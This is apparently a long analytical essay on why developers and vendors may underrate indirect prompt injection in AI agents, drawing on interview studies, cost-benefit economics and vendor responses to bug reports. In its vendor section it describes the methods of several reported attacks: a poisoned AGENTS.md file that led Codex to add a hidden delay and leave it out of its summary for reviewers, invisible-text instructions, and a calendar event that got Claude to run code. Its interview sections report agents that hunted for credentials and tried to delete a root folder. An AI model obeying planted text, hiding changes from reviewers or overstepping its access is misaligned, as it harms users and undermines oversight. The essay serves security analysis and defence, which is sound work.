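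Developers who rely on user complaints to learn about problems could overlook indirect attacks, even if they take every complaint seriously. Users can report a rude answer or a wrong fact because both appear on their screens. They are much less likely to report that a web page contained instructions for the agent, because they probably never saw the page's hidden text. Developers would therefore learn a lot about what happens between the user and the model, but almost nothing about what strangers write to it.

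### Where the attacks in their examples come from

Zhang and colleagues quote several developers on how an agent could go wrong. Sorting these examples by how the harmful text reaches the agent is a rough test of whether the developers thought of retrieved content as a route for attack.

| What the developer described | How the harmful text reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection, compared to database attacks | Not stated |
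| "Crafted prompts" that extract the agent's local knowledge | The user's input |
| Somebody "stealing prompts out of our models" | The user's input |
| A comment that makes a digital presenter meow | A message from the audience |
| A child asking how to make a bomb | The user's input, without malice |
| An agent hunting for database passwords to finish its task | No harmful text and no attacker |

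None of these examples involves a web page, email or document that a stranger wrote and the agent fetched. The two thefts are standard direct injections. The database comparison is harder to classify, but if the developer was thinking of SQL injection, the comparison may well have encouraged the same picture of an attacker typing at a keyboard.

The case of the presenter comes closest to an indirect attack. An audience member sent a "bullet comment", the kind that scrolls across a video, with the words "developer mode" and a command telling the digital human that it was now a cat and should meow 100 times. It did. If the presenter was working for whoever ran the broadcast, the commenter was much like a customer who files a ticket with the shop, an outsider whose words the agent has to read but should not obey. However, the developer called the commenter "a user", and the agent was presumably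 meant to respond to comments, so this is a borderline case between direct and indirect injection. The outcome was also comic, and remembering it that way can make injection seem merely embarrassing.

The developer who described the hunt for passwords kept database credentials in local files. He expected that an agent blocked from finishing its task might look for a way around the protection and read them. He had noticed most of what an indirect attack needs, but not that a stranger could ask the agent to read the credentials.

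Another participant used third-party scraping services, which collect text from other people's websites. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a way to offload ethical concerns. Scraped text can also carry instructions, but nobody mentions this in the published account.

### Leaving security for later, or to someone else

Nine of the 28 developers postponed security and privacy work, saying they lacked time or their project was too early in development. Ten assigned responsibility to others. One said that if something happened on a platform's cloud service, "that's their problems and responsibilities". Another held users responsible for how they used the agent, and a third thought OpenAI had more responsibility because it was a bigger company. Some still accepted that the final responsibility was their own, at least in principle.

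Leaving security to larger companies may make economic sense, but here it also depends on how developers picture the attacker. Six developers did without controls on their own servers because they assumed that reputable services were secure by default. That assumption is sensible if the attacker has to break in, since a large provider is probably better than a student at keeping intruders out of a database. But an attacker can plant a ticket without breaking into anything. Only the developer knows where the trust boundary lies, because the model's provider can't know that the people who write tickets in this shop have no authority to order refunds.

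### How much 28 interviews can show

The count of one in 28 is only a rough guide to how many developers would raise prompt injection unprompted. Even if the participants had been a random sample, the true share could be as high as about 18 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. But they were volunteers, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that volunteers are more engaged than the average independent developer. If so, awareness would be lower in the wider group. Only one participant was trained in security or privacy, so the interviews provide almost no evidence about security engineers.

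Sixteen of the 28 participants mentioned at least some of the risks in Google's Secure AI Framework, a list that includes prompt injection, and one had learned to counter prompt injection in company training. These counts are less bleak than the paper's summary that developers are "blind to security vulnerabilities like prompt injection and evasion". Participants may also have known about risks they didn't mention in a 40-minute conversation.

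A bigger difficulty is that the researchers didn't separate direct from indirect injection. Their script includes a question about whether the agent might be vulnerable to prompt injection, with the example of somebody manipulating it "through carefully crafted malicious inputs". A developer could answer without considering that such input might come from a web page. The script also covers search, external knowledge bases and outside services such as email, but those questions are mostly about what happens to users' data and where it goes, not about who might have written the text that comes back. The questions therefore gave developers little reason to mention a hostile document, which partly explains why none appears in their examples. The researchers evidently knew of indirect injection, since they recommend that platforms let developers practise on mock email systems containing hidden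 malicious instructions.

It is also unclear how many of the 28 agents read anything written by strangers. For an emotional-support agent that receives only its user's messages, the developer is right to watch the user. To show that developers misjudge who could attack, a researcher would need to list everyone who can write text that reaches each agent, ask the developer for the same list, and compare the two. Zhang and colleagues did not do this, so their interviews make it plausible that developers wrongly picture the attacker as the user at the keyboard, but do not establish how common that error is.

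### Interviews from before agents

Similar complaints about practitioners predate tool-using language models. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected machine-learning systems from attack. Of these, 18 had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. Yet most concentrated on traditional software security and lacked the tools or knowledge to protect their models, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*. All but two of the 28 had built their systems with existing toolkits or platforms, and according to the summary, TensorFlow was the only one of the toolkits that offered any tools for testing against such attacks.

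For *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups, asked them to make drawings, and analysed both the interviews and the drawings. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as confusion between attacks specific to machine learning and ordinary security threats. Drawings would suit the question about indirect injection well, because a developer who draws an agent has to decide which arrows lead into it. Zhang's interviewers could also ask for diagrams, but the published findings don't include any.

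Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) studied why defences in industry are weak. Their title quotes a practitioner: "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". According to Zhang and colleagues, the barriers were a lack of institutional motivation and educational resources, and practitioners left the problem to "security guys" or "the IT guys". Independent developers, who have no IT department, leave it to the platform.

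These studies concern older attacks, such as corrupted training data or images altered to fool a classifier, so they can't show what anyone thinks about retrieved text. But they make it less likely that inexperience alone explains the gaps Zhang and colleagues found, since large organisations with mature machine-learning programmes had gaps too. Zhang and colleagues cite the earlier interviews inconsistently, first as evidence of poor awareness and confused mental models, and later as evidence of a "broad threat awareness" that independent developers lack.

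### Developers who know the risks and still do little

Even developers who know about privacy risks often don't protect against them, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the main problem. Between June and August 2024, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 developers, nearly all of them in Europe, about privacy risks in AI for *We are not Future-ready* (2025). This group was far more experienced than the Chinese one, with 14 members who had worked with AI for at least ten years and 13 who had doctorates. The developers were generally familiar with the 19 protective techniques the researchers showed them, but reported little use of most, apart from basic measures such as anonymisation. They objected that the advanced techniques were expensive or slow, or made the product less useful.

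This is the best evidence in the interview literature against the idea that developers underestimate indirect attacks because they picture the attacker as someone typing at a keyboard. It shows developers failing to act on what they knew, with no obvious ignorance to explain the failure.

However, the contrast between the two groups is partly due to the methods used. Klymenko and colleagues sent participants the full interview guide in advance, showed them definitions of the techniques during the interview, and then asked how familiar each one was. Zhang and colleagues looked at what developers brought up unprompted. The first method would show more awareness than the second even if the participants were the same people. Klymenko and colleagues also asked about privacy in general-purpose AI systems, not about prompt injection or agents.

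The developers' reasoning may be more informative than their level of awareness. Each developer ranked five kinds of privacy risk from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Attacks that extract private information from a model came last, with an average rank of 3.28, while misuse such as deepfakes came first with 2.72. The gap is small, and 25 developers produced 23 different orderings, so the ranking means little. But five developers said that extraction attacks were hard to carry out and uncommon. One said that "you need some skills to do that" and that most people have good intentions. Another expected many attacks on a public system but considered them "not a big issue" in more controlled environments.

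Both arguments are reasonable for the attacks under discussion but could fail for indirect injection. An attacker planting a ticket needs some skill at writing persuasive text, but no knowledge of mathematics or access to the model. Whether an environment is controlled also depends on whom the developer counts. Only twelve employees can use the shop's agent, which sounds controlled, but anyone can write to it. A developer who knows about attacks on AI could therefore still dismiss this one by misjudging who could carry it out.

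### Developers inside companies

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on the risks of agents for human users. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these developers are probably more alert to risk than most, and IBM has an AI ethics board and its own governance tools. If developers pictured the attacker as someone at the keyboard only because they lacked training and support, that picture should be rare in this group.

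These developers thought about more than harmful answers. Ten of the 35 discussed agents as a new way for connected tools and data to be attacked or damaged, and 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. One, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect "every step" from prompt injection. That would include the results of tool calls, so this developer's view of the attacker seems to allow for attacks hidden in documents.

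Other examples resemble those from China. One developer feared that a "malicious prompt" would let somebody tamper with or poison the agent's tools. In an indirect attack, the attacker instead reaches the agent through a tool's output. Another developer reported that the company's security team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which is alarming but can happen without an attacker.

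Lee and colleagues also had each developer rank five risks, drawn at random from those the developer had called relevant to their product. One risk, "exploit trust mismatch", covers injection attacks that bypass a trust boundary, and is the closest thing in any of these studies to a rating of indirect injection. Of the six developers who were given it, one ranked it second, two third, two fourth and one last. None ranked it first, but with six developers that would happen about a quarter of the time if the rankings were random.

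The developer who ranked the item last had put off dealing with the risk that Lee and colleagues describe as "exploiting users' trust in their AI agent". That wording suggests the problem is a gullible user rather than a boundary between trusted and untrusted text, so the item's name may have misled people.

A few rankings count against the explanation that developers worry mainly about people with access to the agent. Three of the six also ranked "unauthorized use", in which an attacker gains access to the agent itself. If the explanation were right, they should have ranked it above injection across a trust boundary, but only one did. Three people can't settle the matter, and this kind of injection need not arrive in a document. Still, at least some corporate developers don't rank attackers by how directly they can access the agent.

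The IBM developers resembled the independent ones most in how they divided responsibility. Fifteen of the 35 said they had limited responsibility for risks in components that other teams had built or that fell outside their own role. One team depended on a tool with a known vulnerability that its makers didn't consider a priority. Indirect injection is hard to handle under this division of labour because one team may own the ticket database, another the agent and a third the refund system, and each part works as its owners intended.

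Safeguards can nevertheless protect an agent from attackers its developers never pictured. One IBM developer barred the agent from ever combining a confidential sales database with Google Search, to keep private data from leaking through a query. The rule also closes that route to an attacker, wherever the attack comes from. Ten of the Chinese developers adopted fixed workflows to guard against hallucination, and these could have a similar effect. Looking only at what developers say about attackers would miss this protection.

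In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of indirect protection in 20 interviews with teams that had agents in production or pilot use. The teams prioritized quality and correctness over security and relied on the design of the system to keep it safe. Six gave their agents read-only access, so a hijacked agent could not change anything, and three ran theirs in sandboxes isolated from live systems. These limits apply regardless of who wrote the text the agent reads.

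Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. This stops employees from using the agent to see files they aren't allowed to open, but it does little against indirect injection, because a hijacked agent acts with the permissions of an honest user. Even a read-only agent can leak what it reads if it has a way to send data out.

In a survey that accompanied the interviews, Pan and colleagues found that 52 percent of deployed agents mainly served the organisation's own employees, a setting in which teams expected mistakes to do less harm. Among the 29 or fewer respondents who answered a question about data, 90 percent said their agents took in information from databases and 69 percent said they retrieved confidential or sensitive data, while only 35 percent mentioned persistent public data. These answers describe where the data is kept rather than who wrote it, so although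 most agents seem to work on internal material for internal users, the person at the keyboard may not be the only possible attacker. A shop's ticket database, for example, would count as internal even though customers wrote the tickets.

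## Whether discounting the danger is a reasonable choice

A developer can know exactly who can write to an agent and still leave out a safeguard because it would cost more than the losses it prevents. Practitioners who do that calculation correctly aren't underestimating the danger, even if a security researcher may think they are careless.

### The argument from expected loss

The case for discounting the danger rests on four premises:

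1. Every precaution costs something, whether money, time or usefulness.
2. A precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the reduction in the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the harm the attack would do.
3. For most users of agents the expected loss is small, since recorded losses from injection have so far been small.
4. The person who chooses the precaution also bears the loss.

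*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) applies this reasoning to ordinary internet users. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to explain why people ignore advice about passwords, suspicious links and browser warnings. A common explanation was that they were lazy or didn't understand the danger. Herley argued that they were right to ignore most of it, because advice does more harm than good unless

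ΔCost < Δp × H

Here ΔCost is the effort of following the advice for a year, Δp is how much the advice lowers a person's chance of becoming a victim that year, and H is the harm a victim suffers. Herley argues that security experts usually apply a much weaker test and recommend anything that reduces the risk at all.

Herley's main example is the advice to read web addresses carefully to spot phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. An earlier study had put phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. Someone on the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns that in under three minutes. If following the advice took longer than that each year, it would cost more than it could save, even if it prevented every theft.

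Victims also lose time. Herley assumed that phishing caught 0.37 percent of users a year and that each victim spent ten hours recovering, which averages about 2.2 minutes per user. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Even if the advice eliminated the risk, it would save time overall only if users spent less than 0.4 seconds a day following it. Herley gives roughly this limit for advice that halves the risk, but the correct limit in that case is half as long, which strengthens the argument.

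The same figures explain why experts and users can disagree about how dangerous an attack is. An expert who describes what happens to a victim is describing H, while the average user's loss is p × H. When p is 0.37 percent, a victim loses 270 times as much as the average user. A demonstration of a hijacked agent likewise shows the harm a successful attack does, but not how often successful attacks happen.

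### The calculation for the support agent

To apply the inequality to the shop, suppose its support agent pays 10,000 refunds a year, and 20 of them go to people who planted instructions in a ticket. If the average fraudulent refund is $60, the shop loses $1,200 a year.

The shop could have an employee approve every refund. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 83 hours a year and cost $2,000 at a wage of $24 an hour. Even if the employee caught every fraudulent refund, the shop would save only $1,200. Universal approval would pay for itself only if there were at least 34 such refunds a year. An owner who turns it down is making a good decision, even if a security consultant recommends it.

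Requiring an employee to approve only refunds above $100 would be worthwhile. Suppose 500 legitimate refunds a year are that large, so checking them costs about $100. Suppose also that four of the attackers obtain $150 each, which accounts for half the shop's losses. An employee who catches all four saves the shop $600. If the attackers learn about the limit and ask for $99 instead, the rule still saves about $200. The inequality is therefore a reason not to check every refund, but it doesn't justify going without precautions altogether.

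Both results depend on there being only 20 attacks a year. That number could rise quickly, because anyone who finds wording that works can share it for others to paste into the ticket form. With 200 attacks a year, the expected loss would be $12,000, and universal approval would be well worth its cost. The owner's decision would have become wrong soon after it was made, even though no one at the shop had misjudged the evidence available at the time.

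Precautions also usually prevent only part of a loss. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI has acknowledged that injection attacks on browser agents may never disappear completely. A shop weighing the benefit of a filter should therefore count only the attacks it is likely to stop. This makes expensive filters harder to justify but favours limits such as the refund rule, which reduce the harm of a successful attack.

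The inequality is less reliable for rare disasters. A 1 percent chance of losing $120,000 has the same expected cost as the shop's 20 small frauds, but it could bankrupt the business. A cautious owner would pay more than $1,200 a year to avoid it, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. This matters little for Herley's phishing victims, who mostly lost some time, but it could matter a great deal to a company whose agent can delete its records.

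Herley admits that for most attacks nobody knows how many people fall victim. He treats this as a reason to doubt the experts, since they are asking for more effort. He trusts users' experience that ignoring advice rarely hurts them. Experience is a worse guide for indirect injection, because an attack can go unnoticed. Recorded losses could be low because attacks are rare or because nobody detects them, and the third premise holds only if attacks are rare.

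### When somebody else bears the loss

Herley's calculation applies to advice that requires a little effort from every user every day. The result changes if one company can fix the problem for everybody. Phishing cost each user only 33 cents, but a browser maker that halved it would have saved Americans about $30 million a year. The browser maker might still not have done so, because it wouldn't have received that money.

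An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose choice causes it. Herley's title refers to the externalities that security advice can create. Experts who recommend a daily check treat users' time as free, although Herley estimated that an hour from every American adult online was worth $2.6 billion. A company that skips a safeguard may likewise ignore its customers' losses.

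*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses externalities and other economic ideas to explain why so many systems are insecure. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had studied fraud at cash machines in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and widespread fraud followed. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the people who could protect a system aren't the ones who suffer when it fails.

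American banks spent less on security than the European banks but had much less fraud. Anderson attributes this to their spending the money more effectively. Countries differ in many ways besides their rules on disputed withdrawals, so the comparison can't prove that liability made the difference. But it suggests that a company's security budget is a poor measure of how seriously it takes a risk, since a bank can spend heavily on measures that do little for its customers.

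Anderson also cites an example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000, attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian pointed out that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protected their own machine, but wouldn't pay even $1 to stop it being used against Amazon or Microsoft. The owner could understand the attack and still not pay. Varian proposed making the operators of the networks that the traffic came from bear the cost, so they would pressure their users or supply the software themselves.

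The shop faces a similar choice over its customers' addresses. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance each year of using the agent to steal the records of 2,000 customers. The theft would cost each customer $50 in fraud and wasted time, and the shop itself would lose $5,000 in business. The shop could restrict the agent to sending standard replies to the address on the order. This would reduce the probability to 2 percent but cost $3,000 a year, mostly in slower service.

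| Who bears the loss | Loss if the theft happens | Expected loss prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | $5,000 | $400 |
| The customers | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| Everyone together | $105,000 | $8,400 |

The restriction would cost the shop $3,000 and save it only $400, so the shop leaves the agent as it is. If everyone's losses are counted, the shop should have spent the money. The owner's estimate of the danger and the arithmetic are both correct. Only the fourth premise, that the chooser bears the loss, has changed. If the shop had to compensate its customers in full, the restriction would save it $8,400 a year and would clearly be worth the $3,000.

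In practice, lawsuits, fines and lost customers return some of the cost to the shop. But customers can only take their business elsewhere if they can tell which shops are safe. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to show what happens when they can't. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only the bad ones remain, and the price falls to $1,000. A company that spends heavily on making its agent resist injection has the same problem if buyers can't tell it apart from a competitor that only claims to.

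Competition to be first adds to the pressure. Anderson argues that shipping early and fixing security later can be rational in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Platforms compete for outside developers as well as users, and strict security makes those developers' work harder. Anderson was writing about Windows, but companies that want outside developers to build tools for their agents have a similar incentive.

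### How the responsibility is divided

Several organisations can each make an agent safer, and none of them controls all of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI models, calls security a shared responsibility. The division in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* looks like this when applied to the shop:

| Party | What the Forum expects | Who this is for the shop's agent |
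|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate likely uses, assess general risks, keep improving defences against injection | The company that trained the model |
| Deployers | Isolate the agent, restrict its permissions, check inputs and outputs, monitor it, keep logs where appropriate | The shop |
| Providers of tools and surrounding software | No specific duty in the list | Makers of the ticket and refund software |
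| Third parties that agents deal with | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do | The courier |
| Users | Decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant | The twelve employees |

This division of labour is sensible, but the Forum doesn't say who bears the consequences when it fails, and the list omits the customers whose addresses might leak.

The Forum also tells deployers to weigh security against usability. An agent that can email only approved recipients is safer but less useful, and people may click through frequent confirmations without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. Herley similarly complained that browsers' certificate warnings annoyed users and, as far as he could find, had never saved anyone from harm. These drawbacks are real and belong on the left side of the inequality. A deployer who follows the Forum's advice but counts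 only its own losses on the right side will still reach the same answer as the shop.

Each party can also assume that another is handling the problem. For example, some of the independent developers interviewed in China left security to the platform. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 security professionals, 28 percent relied entirely on the vendor's platform to secure traffic between AI systems and other software, without checking it independently. Vendors sometimes reply to reports of injection by saying the user is responsible.

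### Vendors that declined to fix reported injections

OpenAI's response to a report from NVIDIA is the clearest example of a vendor reasoning from expected loss. In July 2025, NVIDIA's security testers told OpenAI that a malicious software library could hijack the coding agent Codex. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that the library rewrote AGENTS.md, a file Codex reads for project instructions. When the testers asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program, it instead added a five-minute delay and a comment telling other AI systems not to mention the delay. The summary for human reviewers also omitted the delay.

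OpenAI considered how much risk this added to that of an ordinary malicious library, and in August it decided to change nothing. In Herley's terms, Δp × H is small because an attacker whose library is already running on a developer's system could do much the same harm without Codex. NVIDIA, which found the flaw, called OpenAI's assessment fair, although it warned that agents give an old kind of attack a new dimension. Because NVIDIA agreed with OpenAI's reasoning, there is little ground for calling the decision a misperception.

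Google's reasons for dismissing a report about its Gemini assistant are weaker. The security company FireTail hid instructions in text using characters that a model can read but a person can't see. According to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), an attacker could put such text in an email or calendar invitation and wait for the user to ask for a summary. Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that taking action "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*.

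The second part of Google's reply amounts to a claim that Δp is zero. Users who can be fooled by invisible text can also be fooled by visible text, so removing one trick might not help them much. But FireTail found that the trick worked on DeepSeek and Grok and failed on ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, which suggests that a fix was possible and not ruinously expensive. Calling the attack social engineering also ignores the fact that people can decide not to trust a suspicious email, but can't judge instructions they can't see.

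Other vendors have argued that the user accepted the risk. In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported that an attacker could use a calendar event to take over a computer running Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Anthropic's Claude use other software. Its report, *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, describes an event named "Task Management" that contained plain instructions to download and run some code. When the researchers asked Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it", Claude ran the code.

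Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It told Infosecurity Magazine that a victim would have to install the tools deliberately and let them run without asking permission (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). It said users should take the same care installing them as with any other third-party software. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity rating, but that was its own assessment, and it sells security products.

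Anthropic's argument is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who turns off confirmations has chosen convenience over safety, and a vendor that overrode every such choice would make its product worse. It is less clear that the user chose this particular risk. Installing a calendar connector and a tool that runs code doesn't obviously mean agreeing to let anyone who can add an event to the calendar run code on the computer. A user who assumes an attacker needs access to the keyboard could grant both permissions without realising that together they cross a trust boundary.

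The security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry an injection into GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports the vendor's position that this isn't a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks developers whether they trust a folder's authors, should prevent the attack. This position too relies on the user's answer to a general question in place of a judgement about each piece of text the agent will read.

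A larger dispute concerns the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to tools. In 2026 the security company OX Security reported that attackers could abuse the way the protocol starts programs on a user's machine. Only part of its report involved injection. In the code editor Windsurf, hidden instructions on a website could make the assistant edit a settings file and run the attacker's command without the user clicking anything. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, all called the behaviour expected. Anthropic updated its security policy to tell developers to take care. Assured (2026) points out that this leaves the open-source community to secure the protocol.

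This is close to what Anderson predicted for platforms. A stricter protocol would be less convenient for the developers whose tools make it valuable, and much of the loss from a loose one falls on those developers' users. But a company that honestly believed flexibility was worth more than the losses would have made the same decision. OX Security says it ran commands on six production platforms, which shows that attacks were possible but not how much harm they would have done.

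### Why a refusal may be only a matter of classification

A vendor can refuse to call injection a vulnerability and still take it seriously. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that the real flaw is usually what an injection allows the attacker to do. He asks researchers to file reports under names such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". The vendor can then fix the agent's permission to send email, even if it can't prevent the injection itself.

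mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) goes further and objects to calling injections "fixed". Blocking one wording does little, since researchers often find another the same day, and announcing a fix makes defenders complacent. By this argument, a vendor that closes a report without a patch may be more honest than one that blocks the example and declares the problem solved. It would still owe its customers a warning that the danger remains.

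The label "prompt injection" can obscure which attacks qualify for Google's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope. Yet Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an indirect injection that unlocks a door through Google Home and another that emails a summary of someone's inbox to an attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Google probably pays for rogue actions and data theft, whatever caused them, but not for an injection that only changes what the model writes. The security policy of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, similarly excludes reports of injection unless the attack also gets past one of the system's documented boundaries.

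The number of rejected reports is therefore a poor measure of how many vendors underestimate the danger. A better measure may be what vendors tell customers about the reports they accept. The researcher Aonan Guan used injections to steal keys and access tokens from agents made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. All three companies paid him, including $100 from Anthropic and $500 from Microsoft's GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of them published an advisory, so people running older versions didn't know they were at risk. A company that pays for a report has evidently understood it, but if it doesn't tell its users, they can't distinguish a safe product from an unsafe one, like Akerlof's car buyers.

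### Telling the explanations apart

A missing safeguard looks the same whether the cause is good judgement, an externality or a mistake. To identify the cause, a researcher needs to know what the safeguard would cost, whose losses it would prevent, and what the person who left it out believed about the danger.

The shop's options show why all three explanations matter. Its owner is right not to have an employee approve every refund, because that costs more than the fraud. If the owner knows how likely theft is and that customers would bear most of the loss, leaving the agent free to send their data anywhere is an externality. But an owner who skips the $100 check on large refunds gives up at least $200 of the shop's own money, which neither an externality nor a sound calculation easily explains. The owner has most likely misjudged the danger, perhaps by forgetting that strangers write the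 tickets. Cheap precautions that protect the person choosing them are therefore the best place to look for misperception. Even there, Herley would object that attention is limited and a busy owner may reasonably ignore good advice when there is too much of it.

An experiment could separate the causes more directly. If practitioners add safeguards after learning who can write to their agents, with no change in who pays for losses, they had probably misjudged the danger. If they add them only after becoming liable for their customers' losses, they had probably left them out because the customers bore those losses. If neither change has any effect, the safeguards may not be worth their cost, or the practitioners may lack the authority to add them.

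The vendors' decisions are harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic had received detailed reports, so ignorance of the attacks can't explain their refusals. OpenAI gave a reason for thinking that a fix would prevent little harm. For the calendar attack, Anthropic's refusal was reasonable if the interruptions from an extra confirmation would have outweighed the losses it prevented. Neither Anthropic's public replies nor LayerX's report estimates the interruptions or the losses.

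Externalities can also cause misperceptions. The shop would lose only $5,000 if an attacker stole its customers' records, so its owner has little reason to spend a day finding out whether the yearly probability is 1 percent or 10 percent. The owner might well rate the danger too low in a survey. Correcting that estimate wouldn't change the owner's decision, because even at 10 percent the restriction saves the shop only $400 a year. Liability for the customers' losses would give the owner a reason to find out the true probability and act on it.

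## What surveys of developers and security staff show

An explanation is needed only if practitioners really do rate the danger of indirect injection low. The interviews with developers suggest that some barely think about it, but they covered only a few dozen people. Several organisations ran larger surveys of developers and security staff about AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Reported concern ranged from almost universal to very low, largely because the surveys covered different topics.

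### Developers' concern about agents

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that also sells data and software for use with AI, surveys developers every year. In 2025, it asked them how much they agreed with the statement "I have concerns about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents" (Stack Overflow, 2025). Of the 28,930 people who answered, 56 percent agreed strongly and 25 percent agreed somewhat. Of those who answered a separate question, 31 percent said they used agents at work.

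About 1,100 developers and other professionals answered a shorter poll in late April 2026. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, the share using agents at work had risen to 59 percent, and daily use had grown from 14 to 37 percent. The share with strong concerns about security had fallen to 44 percent. The April totals in this table, which include people who agreed only somewhat, come from SecurityBrief US's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026).

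| Concern about agents | Strongly agree, 2025 | All who agree, 2025 | Strongly agree, April 2026 | All who agree, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy of data | 56% | 81% | 44% | 77% |
| Accuracy of information | 57% | 87% | 47% | 82% |

Strong concern about security fell by 12 points, but total concern fell by only 4. Most of the change was therefore from strong to moderate concern, and more than three-quarters of respondents were still concerned.

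The 12-point fall is too large to be explained by random sampling error, which would be about 3 points either way with 1,100 respondents, but neither sample was random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers in general. A poll about agents may also have attracted more people who use them. The share of agent users differs by 28 points between the two samples. If that were the only difference and nobody had changed their mind, non-users would have to be about 43 points more likely than users to feel strong concern to produce the fall. Stack Overflow says only that concerns "diminish a bit" among daily users, so a surplus of agent users probably explains part of the fall at most.

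The breakdown by job title makes the 44 percent figure harder to trust. According to the text description of Stack Overflow's chart, the share who "definitely agree" that they have security and privacy concerns is 12 percent for full-stack developers, 24 percent for senior executives, 29 percent for software architects, and 30 percent for both engineering managers and students. Every group is well below 44 percent. Stack Overflow describes full-stack developers as the majority of respondents, and if they were exactly half, everyone else would have to average 76 percent for the overall figure to reach 44. The accuracy figures have the same problem, since the highest for any group is 41 percent and the overall figure is 47.

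The charts show other signs of carelessness. The figures for students and engineering managers look like a copying error, because they are identical for five of the six statements in the breakdown and differ by only a point on the sixth, about cost. The breakdown has 66 percent of students disagreeing that cost is a barrier, while SecurityBrief US reports that 60 percent of students called cost an issue. Another chart seems to swap two answers from 2025, so that people with no plans to use agents appear as users of other AI tools. Even with these mistakes, the survey shows a fall in concern, and if the breakdown is right, strong concern fell even further than Stack Overflow reported. But the size of the fall is uncertain, so the 12-point figure deserves little weight.

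A bigger problem is that the statement is about data, so a developer would agree with it whether they feared that a model's provider will keep the company's code or that a hostile web page will make the agent leak it. These worries can change separately. Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, notes that most AI providers offer businesses accounts with a promise not to train models on their prompts or documents. Developers at a company with such an account have less reason to worry about privacy, but the promise doesn't affect what an attacker can do with a document.

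The full 2026 survey was much larger than the April poll, with 30,903 responses over seven weeks. Its main questions on AI were about attitudes and trust. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 62 percent of respondents viewed AI tools favourably, and that more than 87 percent had some trust in their output, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The rise is mostly due to a change in the question's wording. Respondents in 2025 chose between degrees of trust and distrust, while those in 2026 chose between statements such as trusting AI "for low-risk work tasks only", which Stack Overflow counted as trust. Almost half trusted the output only when they could easily verify it, and just 7 percent trusted AI with many tasks including important work decisions.

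Being able to check an agent's work easily does little to protect against indirect injection. A developer can check whether the code an agent wrote passes its tests, but the tests usually won't show whether the agent also sent a password to a stranger.

Sacha Greif, who created the State of Web Dev AI survey, asked developers which "general AI risks and issues" concerned them most. Job loss came first, and military use and environmental damage were also prominent (Greif, 2026, *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*). These answers concern AI's effects on society, so they don't show how seriously developers take injection. A developer could put unemployment first and still consider injection the worst technical flaw in their own product. The survey had 7,258 respondents, and developers who already use and care about AI were probably more likely to fill it in, according to its introduction,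 quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*.

### What worries security staff

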